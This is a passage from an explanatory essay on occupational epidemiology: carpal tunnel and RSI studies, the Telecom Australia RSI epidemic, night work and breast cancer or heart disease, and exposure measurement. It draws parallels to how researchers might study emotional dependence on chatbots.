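|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low force, low repetition | 157 | 1 | 0.6% | 1 |
| High force, low repetition | 195 | 2 | 1.0% | 1.8 |
| Low force, high repetition | 143 | 3 | 2.1% | 2.7 |
| High force, high repetition | 157 | 8 | 5.1% | 15.5 |

The paper prints 5.6% for the last group, but 8 out of 157 is 5.1%. The odds of being a case are the number of cases divided by the number of non-cases, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. For a disorder this rare, it is close to the ratio of the two groups' percentages. The ratios in the table also allow for age, sex, years in the job and differences between plants, which is why the last one is higher than the raw counts suggest.

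The estimate of 15.5 is very imprecise because the comparison group had only one case. The paper's standard error implies a margin of error from 1.7 to about 140, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain but its size is not. Silverstein and colleagues concluded that repetition was a stronger risk factor than force, with odds ratios of 5.5 (margin 1.4 to 22) and 2.9 (margin 0.8 to 10), but these margins overlap far too much to support a ranking.

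The team probably missed some of the harm because they examined only people who were at work. At one plant, seven of the 20 pump assemblers they first selected were off work with carpal tunnel syndrome or tendonitis. Including just four of them would have raised the number of cases in the most exposed group from 8 to 12.

The physical examination may have corrected for a difference in reporting. Among men and women doing the same jobs, women had 1.6 times men's odds of meeting the interview criteria, but 0.9 times men's odds when the examiner also had to find physical signs. Neither figure differs reliably from 1, but this is the pattern we would expect if women were more likely than men to mention equally sore wrists.

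The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) reviewed the field in *Musculoskeletal Disorders and Workplace Factors* (1997). Drawing on over 30 epidemiological studies of carpal tunnel syndrome, it found evidence linking the syndrome to repetition, force and vibration separately, strong evidence linking it to combinations of them, and insufficient evidence linking it to awkward postures. Evanoff (1999) judged the review comprehensive in *Work-Related Musculoskeletal Disorders*, an assessment for a National Academies workshop.

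Most of the early studies were cross-sectional and recorded exposure and illness at the same time. Prospective studies, which follow healthy workers over time, have since confirmed that heavy hand work causes carpal tunnel syndrome, but have weakened the case that repetition alone does. In one large cohort study that measured each worker's exposure, the risk rose with peak hand force and with the frequency and duration of forceful movements. The total number of movements and the posture of the wrist made no reliable difference. *Wrist disorders* (Occupational Health at Work, 2007) summarises a Danish study of more than 3,100 workers that also found force to be the main factor, with repetition perhaps adding to it. *Forceful motion key risk factor for carpal tunnel syndrome* (Canadian Occupational Safety) reports a conference speech by Evanoff, who had come to the same view and thought that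 light repetitive work such as computer use did not seem to be a major risk.

Kozak and colleagues, who combined ten reviews covering 143 studies, find stronger support for repetition as a cause and rate the evidence as high quality. None of the ten reviews earned their top grade for method, however, so that rating relies on agreement among a few newer studies. Their most useful result is that risk rose with exposure. They measured exposure against the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists' limit for hand work, which combines force and activity. Workers somewhat below this limit had 1.5 times the risk of those well below it, and workers above it had twice the risk.

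For computer use the odds ratio was 1.7, with an uncertainty range of 0.8 to 3.6, so the data fit anything from slight protection to more than triple the odds. Seidel, Ditchen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Measures of Physical Risk Factors Associated with Work-Related Musculoskeletal Disorders*, found a similar split at the elbow: several measures of force, repetition and twisting were associated with tendon disorders, but working at a computer for more than an hour a day was not. The good evidence comes mostly from factories, although the best-known epidemic of RSI was among office workers.

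### Telecom Australia, 1981–85

Operators at Telecom Australia, the state telephone company, looked up numbers for callers in paper directories. In 1982 the company began giving them computer terminals. In 1983 some of the operators reported pain in their fingers, arms, necks or shoulders. By February 1985 their union put the number of cases at about 1,200, more than seven times the figure eight months earlier. The union had opposed the system from the start because the system threatened up to 30% of the jobs in directory assistance. Similar complaints spread to other parts of the company, the public service and newspaper offices.

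Bruce Hocking, Telecom's director of occupational health, counted 3,976 reports of repetitive strain from 1981 to 1985. Women made 83% of them. The company spent more than $15 million on treatment, rehabilitation, compensation and redundancies, and 644 people reported symptoms lasting over 26 weeks. Hocking's most informative figures are the rates by occupation. Over the five years, there were 343 reports per 1,000 telephonists who used keyboards, 284 per 1,000 clerical workers, 116 per 1,000 process workers and 34 per 1,000 telegraphists.

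Telegraphists typed for a living, and far faster than telephonists. Directory operators pressed perhaps 20 keys a minute, or 1,200 an hour. In *Pain from keyboard strain*, a 1989 New Zealand newspaper article, a doctor who thought keyboard work was harmful said trouble started at 10,000 to 11,000 keystrokes an hour. Telecom's 500 or so telegraphists made 17 reports of repetitive strain, compared with the roughly 170 expected at the telephonists' reporting rate.

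### Five explanations and what they predict

Australian doctors argued about the cause for most of the decade. Bammer and Martin (1988) reviewed their papers and letters. On the orthodox view, work had injured muscles, tendons or nerves. Many doctors who held it also thought that pressure and lack of control at work made injury likelier. Critics replied that patients were relabelling ordinary fatigue, that compensation rewarded illness, or that psychological distress and alarming publicity were producing real pain without any injury. Each explanation leads one to expect a different pattern of reports:

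| Explanation | Dose | Place | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical injury | More reports with more force, speed or hours | Similar wherever the work is the same | Follows changes in physical load |
| Work organisation | More reports with pressure, monotony and lack of control | Differs between offices with the same equipment | Follows reorganisations |
| Ordinary aches relabelled | Weak, since tiring work does cause aches | Pain similar everywhere, reports high where people call it an injury | Pain steady while reports jump |
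| Compensation | Little or none | Follows the rules on payment | Follows changes in the rules, and patients recover after a settlement |
| Expectation | More reports among people who hear more warnings | Clusters where colleagues fall ill | Follows publicity |

The telegraphists are very hard to reconcile with the view that more keystrokes caused more injury. Early studies of the epidemic also count against it. *Repetitive strain injury* (Rothmore, 2014) reports that incidence in those studies did not depend on weekly hours or length of employment, but that people who were satisfied with their jobs had much lower rates, even where the furniture and equipment were poor.

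Defenders of the injury view could answer that keystrokes were the wrong measure. Bammer and Martin note that many of them blamed static load, the strain of holding the same muscles tense. Typists had to stop to change the paper, while people at terminals could sit still for hours. This answer is reasonable and would explain why slow typing did not protect the telephonists. It fits less well with the finding about weekly hours, since part-timers hold their arms up for less time. But people in pain may cut their hours, which would hide a real effect, and a survey taken at one moment cannot show whether that happened.

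Comparisons between workplaces favour work organisation and expectation as explanations for differences in RSI rates. In *Problems of computer workers*, the surgeon Patkin (1989) mentions pairs of outwardly similar telephone exchanges with markedly different rates. Patkin also contrasts the Advertiser newspapers in Adelaide, which introduced computers without difficulty, with the Fairfax papers in Sydney, which had strikes and other trouble. Patkin reports that observers attributed these differences to management style and how far employers had consulted their staff. In 1988, management consultants compared Telecom with four American regional telephone companies. The American operators worked longer hours on the line, answered more calls per hour and handled more than twice as many calls a year, but reported very little RSI.

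Critics went further and wrongly called RSI an Australian disease. *Work-related Musculoskeletal Disorders in Korea and Japan* describes an outbreak among Japanese key-punch operators around 1960, when banks and stockbrokers brought in mainframe computers, and another in Korea about 30 years later. *Epidemiological evolution of repetitive strain injuries and work-related musculoskeletal disorders in Brazil* describes an "epidemic" there in the 1990s, mainly in industry. Even the comparison with the United States did not last, because by 1989 Patkin was describing failed treatment, including surgery, for carpal tunnel syndrome among directory operators in Denver.

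These outbreaks rule out a purely Australian cause, but they don't rule out expectation, which can spread in any country. Complaints also differed between countries. Patkin observed that computer users in Scandinavia and Japan worried about their necks and shoulders, and Americans about their eyes and radiation in pregnancy, while in Britain there had until recently been little public concern. Physical strain from much the same machines should have produced more similar complaints across countries.

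The timing is harder to interpret than either side assumed. *The Canberra Times* ran one article on RSI in 1982, five in 1983, 31 in 1984, 47 in 1985 and 54 in 1986. Cases rose over the same years, as the expectation theory predicts, but the number of terminals also rose. Cases peaked around 1985, a year before the articles did, so newspaper coverage alone can't explain the decline.

The decline in reports also does not show that the pain went away. Bammer and Martin (1992), in *Repetition Strain Injury in Australia*, point out that employers had brought in new furniture and rest breaks, that the authorities had stopped routinely publishing statistics, and that the *Medical Journal of Australia* had refused articles and letters on RSI for over a year. Workers also had good reason not to report pain, because they had learned that the label could mark them as malingerers. Yet office workers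 everywhere went on to use keyboards far more, and no outbreak on Telecom's scale followed. That would have been very unlikely if light typing injured a third of the people who did it.

Compensation alone explains the least. Australian workers could claim for injuries before 1983, so compensation cannot account for the sudden rise, though it may have made claims easier to sustain once they began. Critics maintained that patients recovered after their settlements, but Bammer and Martin found no good evidence that people with RSI benefited from their disability. In the only test of psychological vulnerability they knew of, people with RSI scored no higher for neuroticism than a comparison group. They also object, fairly, that critics demanded objective signs of injury but diagnosed hysteria or compensation neurosis without publishing criteria for either.

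Patkin found only one medical study of publicity's effects that had a comparison group. In it, the hysterectomy rate in one Swiss canton fell by a quarter after newspapers there reported that surgeons performed too many. This shows that publicity can affect decisions about treatment, but it tells us little about pain. *The Australian RSI epidemic 30 years on* (2018) treats the nocebo effect, harm that comes from expecting harm, as the main lesson for public health. Rothmore also describes how stress may cause real pain through a physical process. Stress makes people tense their muscles without noticing, which reduces the supply of nutrients and the removal of waste.

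David Ferguson, a leading Australian occupational physician, attributed most cases to muscle disorders in 1984. By 1987 he had changed his mind and called the epidemic "a complex psychosocial phenomenon with elements of mass hysteria". He said this came on top of widespread discomfort, fatigue and illness. The evidence most plausibly suggests that many office workers already had aches, that badly organised work made some of them worse, and that alarm and a new diagnosis then turned many of these workers into cases. No one knows how much of the total each factor caused, or what physical basis, if any, the diffuse pain has.

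Anonymous surveys asking the same kinds of workers the same questions about pain, before the terminals arrived and every year afterwards, could have largely settled whether pain had become more common. If the proportion in pain had stayed near half while reports rose sevenfold, the increase would have been in reporting. Nobody conducted such surveys, and it was too late to start once RSI was widely known.

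### Measuring dependence on chatbots

Emotional dependence on AI poses most of the same difficulties as repetitive strain. No scan or blood test detects it. Milder forms are common in people who are doing fine, and loneliness, depression or a bad year at school can produce similar behaviour. "Dependence" may also cover several conditions, as "RSI" did.

The Michigan studies suggest a starting point for defining chatbot dependence. A usable case definition might require that a person has tried and failed to cut down, is distressed when the service is unavailable, and has neglected sleep, work or friends for at least a month, all starting after regular use began. The interviewer who applies it should not know how much the person uses chatbots. Where possible, evidence other than the person's own account, such as school attendance or a relative's description, should support the diagnosis. Heavy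 use must not be part of the definition, because a study would then find that heavy users are more often dependent even if chatbots do not cause dependence.

Researchers should define the illness before the public has a settled idea of it, because people who have read a list of symptoms may recognise them in themselves. It is already late to do this for chatbots, since newspapers write about AI addiction and incident databases contain reports of it. Researchers can still set a baseline for newer products, and in countries and age groups that have heard less about the problem. If they later improve the definition, they should also keep counting cases by the old one for some years. Otherwise nobody will be able to tell whether a change in the number of cases comes from the illness or from the new definition.

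People who have not seen the complaints should grade exposure, preferably from usage records. A user who worries about being addicted may overestimate the hours, while one who is ashamed may understate them. First impressions of exposure are also unreliable, as Silverstein's team found when they had to reclassify ten jobs. The telegraphists' experience is a reason not to rely on message counts alone. A programmer may send a chatbot hundreds of messages in a day and feel no ill effects, while someone who sends 20 to a simulated partner at two in the morning may be in trouble. Researchers should name several measures in advance, such as hours, time of night and type of use, and publish the results for all of them, including those that show no association.

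Researchers need to measure reporting habits separately from symptoms. Clinics, helplines and company complaint desks see only people who come forward, and employers' injury logs have a similar weakness. A yearly survey of users and non-users could ask about symptoms, whether the person sought help, and whether they had heard that chatbots can be addictive. If 10% of users had symptoms every year but the share of all users seeking help rose from 1% to 3%, clinics would see three times as many patients, and newspapers would probably report a tripling of AI dependence. The survey would show that the problem had not grown and that more people were getting help. The survey could also ask about a symptom that chatbots can't plausibly cause. If reports of that symptom rose too, people would probably just be more willing to report symptoms.

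Warnings may themselves make some people feel worse, although the asbestos companies' silence did far more damage than any warning could have. A school district could test this by introducing lessons on AI dependence in a randomly chosen half of its schools a year before the rest. If pupils in the early schools report more distress but sleep, study and see their friends as much as pupils in the other schools, the lessons have changed what pupils say about themselves and perhaps how they feel. If they report more distress but spend fewer nights talking to chatbots and sleep better, the warning has worked.

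## How was night work linked to disease when both are common?

Doctors can confirm a heart attack or breast cancer with tests, which they couldn't do for most aching arms, but these diseases are hard to link to night work because both the diseases and the work are common. In *Night Shift Work and Breast Cancer Incidence*, Travis, Balkwill and colleagues (2016) followed half a million British women with an average age of 69. About one in seven had ever regularly worked nights, and about one in 300 developed breast cancer each year. A tumour doesn't show whether night work caused it, so researchers can only compare cancer rates between women who worked nights and women who didn't, and that difference is small if it exists at all. Many of the feared harms from chatbots would be just as hard to detect.

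### The paper mill

*Increased risk of ischaemic heart disease in shift workers* (Knutsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1986) reports a 15-year study of 504 Swedish paper-mill workers. Ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries deprive the heart muscle of blood, was 2.2 times as common among people with 11 to 15 years of shift work as among day workers, and 2.8 times as common among those with 16 to 20 years. Age and smoking did not explain the difference. A risk that rises with exposure is usually good evidence of a cause, as it was when Merewether and Price compared asbestos workers by length of service. But among people with more than 20 years of shift work, the ratio dropped sharply.

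Knutsson and colleagues attributed the drop to selection. In their explanation, shift workers who fell ill or could not tolerate the hours moved to day jobs or left, so the people still on shifts after 20 years were unusually tough. If so, the healthy worker effect, which made the New York insulators look healthier than other men in the 1940s, also operated within a single mill.

A British study from 1996, *Shiftwork and mortality from ischaemic heart disease*, found no overall excess of heart deaths among shift workers, with a ratio of 0.90. But the risk was below normal while people were working shifts and above normal in the first five years after they moved to day work. People with failing hearts had probably asked for day jobs, and a simple comparison would have attributed their deaths to day work. Analysts can account for such moves only if they know the date of every job change.

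The Swedish ratios were imprecise because the study had only 504 workers, and larger studies have found smaller ratios. *Cardiovascular mortality in a Swedish cohort of female industrial workers* cites a 2012 analysis that combined earlier studies and put the ratio for heart attacks in shift workers at 1.23 (margin of error 1.15 to 1.31). *Rotating night shift increases risk of CHD in women* describes a 24-year study of 189,158 American nurses that found a small increase in heart disease after five or more years of rotating nights. At a ratio of 1.23, shift work would account for about one in five heart attacks among shift workers, compared with nearly two in three at the paper mill's ratio of 2.8.

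### Nurses and waitresses

The suspicion that night work raises breast cancer risk began with the effect of light on melatonin, a hormone the body makes mainly at night. Even fairly weak light cuts its production. In the laboratory, melatonin slows the growth of breast cancer cells, and low levels may raise oestrogen, which promotes the disease. Totally blind women, whose melatonin does not respond to light, have roughly half the breast cancer risk of other women. *Increased Breast Cancer Risk among Women Who Work Predominantly at Night* (Hansen, 2001) sets out this reasoning and was one of two studies that year to test it on large numbers of working women.

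The other study, *Rotating night shifts and risk of breast cancer in women* (Schernhammer, Laden and colleagues, 2001), used the Nurses' Health Study, a long-running postal survey of American nurses. In 1988 the nurses reported how many years they had worked rotating nights, meaning at least three nights in a month that also included day or evening shifts. Over the next ten years 2,441 of the 78,562 women developed breast cancer. The rate ratio was 1.08 both for nurses with 1 to 14 years of rotating nights and for those with 15 to 29, which is not reliably different from 1. It was 1.36 for those with 30 years or more. Few nurses had worked nights for that long, and the margin of error implies between 50 and 60 cancers among them, about 15 more than expected.

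Hansen ran a case–control study of 7,035 Danish women who had developed breast cancer between the ages of 30 and 54, matching each with a woman born in the same year who did not have cancer. Denmark's compulsory pension fund had recorded every employer and every start and finish date since 1964, so he did not have to rely on the women's memory of their jobs. The fund did not record working hours, so Hansen used a 1976 interview survey of 2,603 women to estimate the share in each trade who worked at night. He counted a woman as a night worker if she had spent at least six months in a trade where that share was 60% or more. These trades were catering, air transport, land transport and drinks manufacturing. The odds ratio for breast cancer was 1.5 for night workers, and 1.7 for women with more than six years in those trades.

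To keep the two groups distinct, Hansen left out trades where 40% to 59% of women worked at night, including hospitals, by far the largest employer on his list. The omitted women numbered 754 with cancer and 1,011 without, which gives a raw odds ratio of about 0.73 against the daytime trades. Combining every trade with at least 40% night work gives about 0.9. Unlike Hansen's figures, these are not adjusted for childbearing or social class. Still, if night work alone explained the differences in risk, the omitted trades should have shown a small excess of cancer, but they showed a deficit. Something else about waitresses and air crew may explain part of Hansen's 1.5. Women in catering drank nearly twice as much alcohol as the average female employee, but the difference was only about three drinks a week, which would raise the risk by a few per cent.

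### Half a million women and no excess

In 2007 the World Health Organization's cancer research body, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), classified shift work that disrupts the body's daily rhythm as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Britain's Health and Safety Executive then called for better evidence and helped fund the work by Travis and colleagues, based mainly at Oxford.

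Travis and colleagues asked women in two large British studies about night work and used answers from a third. In the largest, the Million Women Study, 673 of the women who had ever worked nights developed breast cancer. The rate ratio was 1.00 both for any night work and for 20 years or more. Travis and colleagues then combined their three studies with the seven earlier ones that had recorded night work before anyone fell ill. Across 1.4 million women, the ratio was 0.99 (0.95 to 1.03) for any night work and 1.01 (0.93 to 1.10) for 20 years or more. They concluded that the agency's classification was "no longer justified".

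The combined figures rule out a large average effect, but a small one is much harder to exclude. To detect a true 10% rise four times out of five, researchers need nearly 900 cancers among long-term night workers, and the ten studies together had fewer than 1,000. The results for long-term work also differed between studies by more than chance would easily explain, until the team substituted newer results for the American nurses.

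### Why the results differ

*Rotating Night Shift Work and Risk of Invasive Breast Cancer in Women* (Wegrzyn, Tamimi and colleagues, 2017) reported those newer results in full. It extended the follow-up of the 1988 nurses to 24 years and added a second, younger group. The ages in this table matter as much as the ratios.

| Study | Age of the women | Follow-up | Measure of night work | Most exposed group | Rate ratio (margin) |
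|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schernhammer and colleagues | 42–67 at start | 10 years | Years of rotating nights, reported once | 30+ years | 1.36 (1.04–1.78) |
| Hansen | 30–54 at diagnosis | Job records back to 1964 | Share of night workers in the trade | 6+ months | 1.5 (1.2–1.7) |
| Travis and colleagues, Million Women Study | 69 on average | 2.6 years | Years of night work, reported once | 20+ years | 1.00 (0.81–1.23) |
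| Wegrzyn and colleagues, older nurses | 42–67 at start | 24 years | Years of rotating nights, reported once | 30+ years | 0.95 (0.77–1.17) |
| Wegrzyn and colleagues, younger nurses | 24–42 at start | 24 years | Years of rotating nights by 1989 | 20+ years | 2.16 (1.24–3.76) |

Among the older nurses, the excess risk found in 2001 had disappeared. When Wegrzyn and colleagues split the follow-up, women with 30 or more years of night work had a ratio of 1.26 in the first ten years and 0.68 in the remaining 14. By 1996 only 3% of this group still worked rotating nights, so the later years cover mostly retired women. Wegrzyn and colleagues favour the interpretation that night work raises the risk but that the effect fades after a woman stops. They attribute the 0.68 itself to chance, but chance could also have produced the 1.26.

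The strongest figure in the table comes from the younger nurses and is based on the fewest women. Only 162 of the 114,559 younger nurses had worked 20 years of rotating nights by 1989. Their average age was 41, so they must have started at about 20 and worked nights almost continuously. The margin of error implies only about a dozen cancers among them. Shorter periods of night work showed no excess, and a ratio that jumps only in the smallest group deserves suspicion. However, breast tissue is still developing in early adulthood, which may make it more vulnerable then.

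If the harm does fade, the Million Women Study was poorly suited to detecting it. Most of its night workers had probably stopped working nights long before they were surveyed. The study also excluded women who had already had cancer, as such studies normally do, so it would have left out a woman whose night work gave her a tumour at 50.

Comparison groups can hide an effect too. UK Biobank, the third of the British studies, recorded only women's current jobs, so a nurse who had worked nights for two decades and stopped the year before counted as unexposed. Its ratio for night workers was 0.78, which probably reflects who stays on nights rather than any protective effect. Travis and colleagues point out that excluding the study would hardly change their combined result. A survey that sorted people into current users and non-users of companion chatbots would have the same problem, because the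 non-users would include everyone who had quit after the chatbot harmed them.

Crude definitions of night work also made the link harder to detect. A yes-or-no question groups a student who worked nights for one summer with a midwife who worked them for thirty years. Jones, Schoemaker and colleagues (2019), in *Night shift work and risk of breast cancer in women*, followed 102,869 British women and found no increase in risk for night work in the previous ten years (a ratio of 1.00), but the risk rose with the average hours of night work per week. The American question covered only rotating nights, so a nurse who worked only nights could truthfully answer "never" and be counted in the comparison group. That flaw is probably minor among hospital staff. *Validity of self-reported night shift work among women*, a Danish study, found in payroll records that at least 90% of women who worked nights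 would have met the American definition.

Night work that ended long ago probably has little or no effect on breast cancer risk. Working many nights in her twenties and thirties may raise a woman's risk for some years afterwards, but the evidence for this is thin.

### Hazard and risk

IARC re-evaluated night shift work in 2019 and reached the same conclusion. Its working group assessed three kinds of evidence separately and then combined them (*Night Shift Work*, 2020).

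1. Evidence from people was "limited". Studies had linked night work to cancers of the breast, prostate, colon and rectum, but the working group could not rule out other explanations.
2. Evidence from animals was "sufficient". In one laboratory, three strains of mice kept on shifting schedules of light and dark developed more liver cancer than mice on a regular 12-hour cycle. In another, mice under continuous light developed more lymphomas and lung cancers.
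3. Evidence on mechanism was "strong". In experiments, altered light schedules weakened the immune system, caused chronic inflammation and made cells multiply.

The human evidence alone would have classed night work as "possibly" carcinogenic. Evidence from animal experiments raised it one step, to "probably". These experiments are an imperfect guide, because mice are active at night and the tumours in these two key reports were not in the breast.

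The working group gave more weight to case–control studies than to cohort studies, the kind Travis and colleagues had combined, because case–control researchers usually take a full work history from each woman, while many cohorts rely on one or two questions. It rated especially highly a pooled case–control analysis with more than 6,000 cancers, which found the excess mainly in women who had not reached menopause. Travis and colleagues preferred cohorts because women with cancer, searching for a reason, may remember more of their night shifts than healthy women do, or may be more willing to join a study of night work. Both criticisms are valid. Hansen avoided the memory problem by using pension records, but had to guess the women's working hours.

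The 2019 working group left the human evidence at "limited", the same rating as in 2007. Even so, *Hazards*, a British campaign magazine that had called the Oxford study "bad science", wrote that the 2019 verdict "established IARC had been right all along".

The two sides were also answering different questions. A hazard is something that can cause cancer under some circumstances, while a risk is the chance that it will do so at a given exposure. IARC classifies hazards by the strength of the evidence, so two agents in the same category may differ a thousandfold in the number of cancers they cause. The Canadian magazine Maclean's, in *Denmark pays women who developed breast cancer after working the night shift*, told readers that the agency considered shift work as bad for cancer risk as anabolic steroids and diesel exhaust, a comparison the classification does not support. It is quite possible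 that night work is a real hazard but adds almost no risk for most night workers. Researchers who show that chatbots can make some people dependent have likewise identified a hazard, but they must still measure how many users it affects.

### Thirty-eight Danish women

Denmark compensated some night workers with breast cancer before the risk estimates had settled. *Shift work and cancer* (2009), an editorial in the *BMJ*, reports that the national board of industrial injuries had compensated 38 women with the disease who had worked nights for at least 20 years. According to Maclean's, the women had to have worked at least one night a week and have no family history of breast cancer.

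At the 2001 nurses' ratio of 1.36, night work would account for 26% of such cancers, or about ten of the 38, but nobody could have said which ten. None of the 38 would have met the British test of a doubled risk. Danish practice looks equally strict on paper. Breast cancer from night work is not on the official list of occupational diseases, so a committee considers each claim and must find that a link is more likely than not. Of the breast cancer ratios in the table, only the one for the 162 young nurses is high enough to meet that standard.

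The family-history rule makes sense if night work adds the same number of cancers whether or not cancer runs in a woman's family, because night work would then explain a smaller share of the cancers in families prone to them. It makes much less sense if night work and inherited risk multiply each other's effects, as asbestos and smoking nearly do.

Denmark later tightened the terms after a scientific review in 2013, according to Retsinformation, the state's legal database. The authorities normally no longer send the committee claims from people who worked one night a week for less than 25 years. People who worked several nights a week for 20 to 25 years may still have their claims considered. A long gap between the last night shift and the diagnosis also counts against a claim, whereas mesothelioma usually appears decades after exposure. The later nurses' results, in which the excess disappeared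 after retirement, give the Danish rule some support.

After the 2019 classification, claims for prostate and colorectal cancer could also go to the committee. EUROGIP's *DENMARK: cancer and night shift work*, a bulletin from a French organisation that follows occupational risks across Europe, reports that Denmark left its official list unchanged because the human evidence was still limited.

### Payroll records

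Hospitals pay extra for night work, so their payroll systems record each shift to the hour. Researchers in Denmark, Sweden and Finland have linked these records to national cancer registers using each resident's personal identification number. This avoids relying on workers' memory and lets researchers count consecutive nights or hours of rest between shifts, which few people could recall.

The first results were mostly reassuring. *Short-term effects of night shift work on breast cancer risk*, by Vistisen, Garde and colleagues, found no raised risk after recent night work in Denmark. *Night work and breast cancer risk*, by Gustavsson, Bigert and colleagues (2023), followed 25,585 nurses and nursing assistants in Stockholm, of whom 299 developed breast cancer between 2009 and 2016. The ratio for any night work was 0.96. By duration, it was 1.08 for one to three years, 0.65 for four to seven,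 and 2.80 for eight or more, with no consistent trend. Among women past menopause, the ratio for eight or more years was 4.33, based on five cancers.

The largest recent study, *Night shift work and breast cancer risk* (Shiri, Vanttola and colleagues, 2026), followed 42,379 women in public employment in Finland for an average of 9.8 years, and 945 of them developed breast cancer. The study tested more than a dozen features of the women's schedules, including the number of nights, the length of shifts and the rest between them. None was associated with breast cancer in the group as a whole.

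Dividing the women by age revealed associations. Among those aged 50 or over, women who worked three or more nights in a row had a ratio of 1.64 (1.22 to 2.21). Among younger women, those whose shift work included nights had a lower risk than day workers (0.73), and those on morning shifts had a higher one (1.36). Night shifts seem unlikely to protect younger women, or morning shifts to harm them, so these results may be due to chance or to younger women in poor health avoiding night shifts.

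Shiri and colleagues warn that 5% to 10% of their notable results may be due to chance, but the true share is probably higher. If schedules had no effect, about 5% of all the comparisons would still look notable, and all of those would be due to chance. The result for three nights in a row is stronger than most, since chance would produce one that strong only about once in 900 comparisons. But an earlier study that also found a raised risk in older Finnish women drew on the same workforce, and the pooled case–control analysis found the excess in younger women instead. Researchers need to test the Finnish result in another country before anyone relies on it.

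The Stockholm records give exact hours, but they begin in 2008, when 45% of the women were already 50 or older. A nurse who had worked nights for 25 years and switched to days in 2007 would have entered the study as someone who had never worked at night. The women with eight or more recorded years of night work were on nights for almost the whole period, and some had probably worked them long before. Their high ratio may reflect those unrecorded decades or chance, and only longer follow-up can show which. An AI company's usage logs can time every message to the second, but they also miss a person's earlier use when that person opens a new account or switches from a rival service.

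## How can exposure be measured, at work and with AI?

Most occupational studies have a wider gap in their records than the one the Stockholm payroll left, because nobody measured the exposure while it was happening. Epidemiologists fill the gap by combining any surviving measurements with each person's job history.

### One worker's dose in Harare

*Prediction of Asbestos-Related Diseases (ARDs) and Chrysotile Asbestos Exposure Concentrations* (Mutetwa, Moyo and Brouwer, 2022) uses the records of two Zimbabwean factories that made asbestos-cement sheets and pipes. The company's safety staff attached a small pump to a worker, and it drew a litre of air a minute through a filter for about four hours. They made the filter transparent with acetone vapour and counted the longer, thinner fibres under a microscope. The records hold 3,066 of these samples from 1996 to 2020, which cover roughly one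 in 1,600 of the hours worked by a workforce of about 400.

A job-exposure matrix covers the other 1,599 hours by assuming that people who did the same job in the same period breathed much the same air. It is a table that assigns an exposure level to each job title and period. These are three of the jobs at the Harare factory, with the average number of fibres per millilitre of air:

| Job | 1996–2000 | 2001–2008 |
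|---|---|---|
| Sawing sheets to size | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Emptying bags of asbestos into the machine | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Moulding wet cement goods | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Suppose a man emptied bags from 1996 to 1998, sawed sheets from 1999 to 2004 and moulded goods from 2005 to 2008. His cumulative dose is the concentration in each job multiplied by the years he spent there, added up across the three jobs.

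1. Emptying bags, 1996–98: 3 × 0.13 = 0.39
2. Sawing, 1999–2000: 2 × 0.19 = 0.38
3. Sawing, 2001–04: 4 × 0.13 = 0.52
4. Moulding, 2005–08: 4 × 0.11 = 0.44

The total is 1.73 fibre/ml-years. The British standard of 1969, 2 fibres for a 50-year career, allowed 100.

He would have reached the same total in a single year at 1.73 fibres, but the two histories may not be equally dangerous. Mutetwa and colleagues note that for mesothelioma the length of exposure seems to matter most. The review *Considering Exposure Assessment in Epidemiological Studies of Chronic Health in Military Populations* advises trying several measures when the mechanism is unclear, since cumulative dose usually suits chronic disease and short peaks suit acute effects. Total hours with a chatbot over three years and hours in the heaviest week are also different exposures, and nobody yet knows which matters more.

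*Job-Exposure Matrix* (Descatha, Fadel and colleagues, 2022) traces the method to 1983. The largest matrix it describes is based on 356,551 measurements of five lung carcinogens from 19 countries. Where measurements are scarce, experts estimate exposure. For *Development of job-exposure matrices for trichloroethylene, tetrachloroethylene, and formaldehyde in Chinese workplaces*, two epidemiologists separately rated exposure to the three chemicals across 478 job titles and four calendar periods.

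The work histories often come from the workers themselves. *Associations Between Occupational Exposures and Cough Subclasses Among Middle‐Aged Australians* used calendars in which Tasmanians aged about 53 listed every job they had ever held. The researchers coded these jobs and linked them to a matrix. People remember their jobs far better than how much dust was in the air. The matrix also gives sick and healthy workers the same figure for the same job, so illness cannot bias the estimate. Hansen's survey of which Danish trades worked at night served as a crude matrix of this kind.

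A drawback of job-exposure matrices is that they give everyone in a job the same figure, however differently people worked. Descatha and colleagues say that matrices work best when exposure differs a lot between jobs and little within them.

### How a ratio of 1.5 becomes 1.28

Suppose researchers study 10,000 people, half of them exposed to something that raises the yearly risk of an illness from 2% to 3%. Their measure of exposure correctly identifies 70% of the exposed people (its sensitivity) and 90% of the unexposed people (its specificity), so it puts 1,500 exposed people in the unexposed group and 500 unexposed people in the exposed group.

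| Group | People | Cases | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly exposed | 5,000 | 150 | 3% |
| Truly unexposed | 5,000 | 100 | 2% |
| Classified as exposed | 4,000 | 115 | 2.9% |
| Classified as unexposed | 6,000 | 135 | 2.25% |

The true rate ratio is 1.5, but the researchers observe about 1.28, so the estimated attributable fraction falls from 33% to 22%. To detect the effect four times out of five, the study would need about 7,600 people with perfect measurement, but it needs about 21,000 with this measure.

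Misclassification hides more of an effect when the exposure is rare. If only 5% of people were exposed and the measure were just as accurate, most of those classified as exposed would not have been, and the ratio would shrink to 1.12. A survey question that mistakes one in ten ordinary chatbot users for users of companion chatbots could hide a real harm almost completely.

Researchers who know the two error rates can correct this distortion. Here 70% of the truly exposed plus 10% of everyone else must add up to the 4,000 people classified as exposed, which is possible only if 5,000 were truly exposed. The same calculation for the 250 cases puts 150 among the truly exposed, which restores the ratio of 1.5. To learn the error rates, researchers have to check a sample of people against a better measure.

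The calculation assumes that sick and healthy people are misclassified at the same rate, which is often untrue of questionnaires. Suppose the exposure has no effect and 2% of people fall ill in both groups. Healthy people answer with the error rates above, but sick people are looking for a cause and are ten percentage points more likely to say they were exposed, whether or not they were. This difference in answers alone produces an observed ratio of 1.49, nearly as large as the effect to be detected in the first example.

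In *Evaluation of the Validity of Job Exposure Matrix for Psychosocial Factors* (2014), Solovieva, Pensola and colleagues estimated such error rates for a Finnish matrix of stressful working conditions. At those rates, a true odds ratio of 1.5 would appear as 1.07 to 1.27, depending on the condition and the worker's sex. Even a study of 5,000 men and 5,000 women would reliably detect only two of the ten associations they considered.

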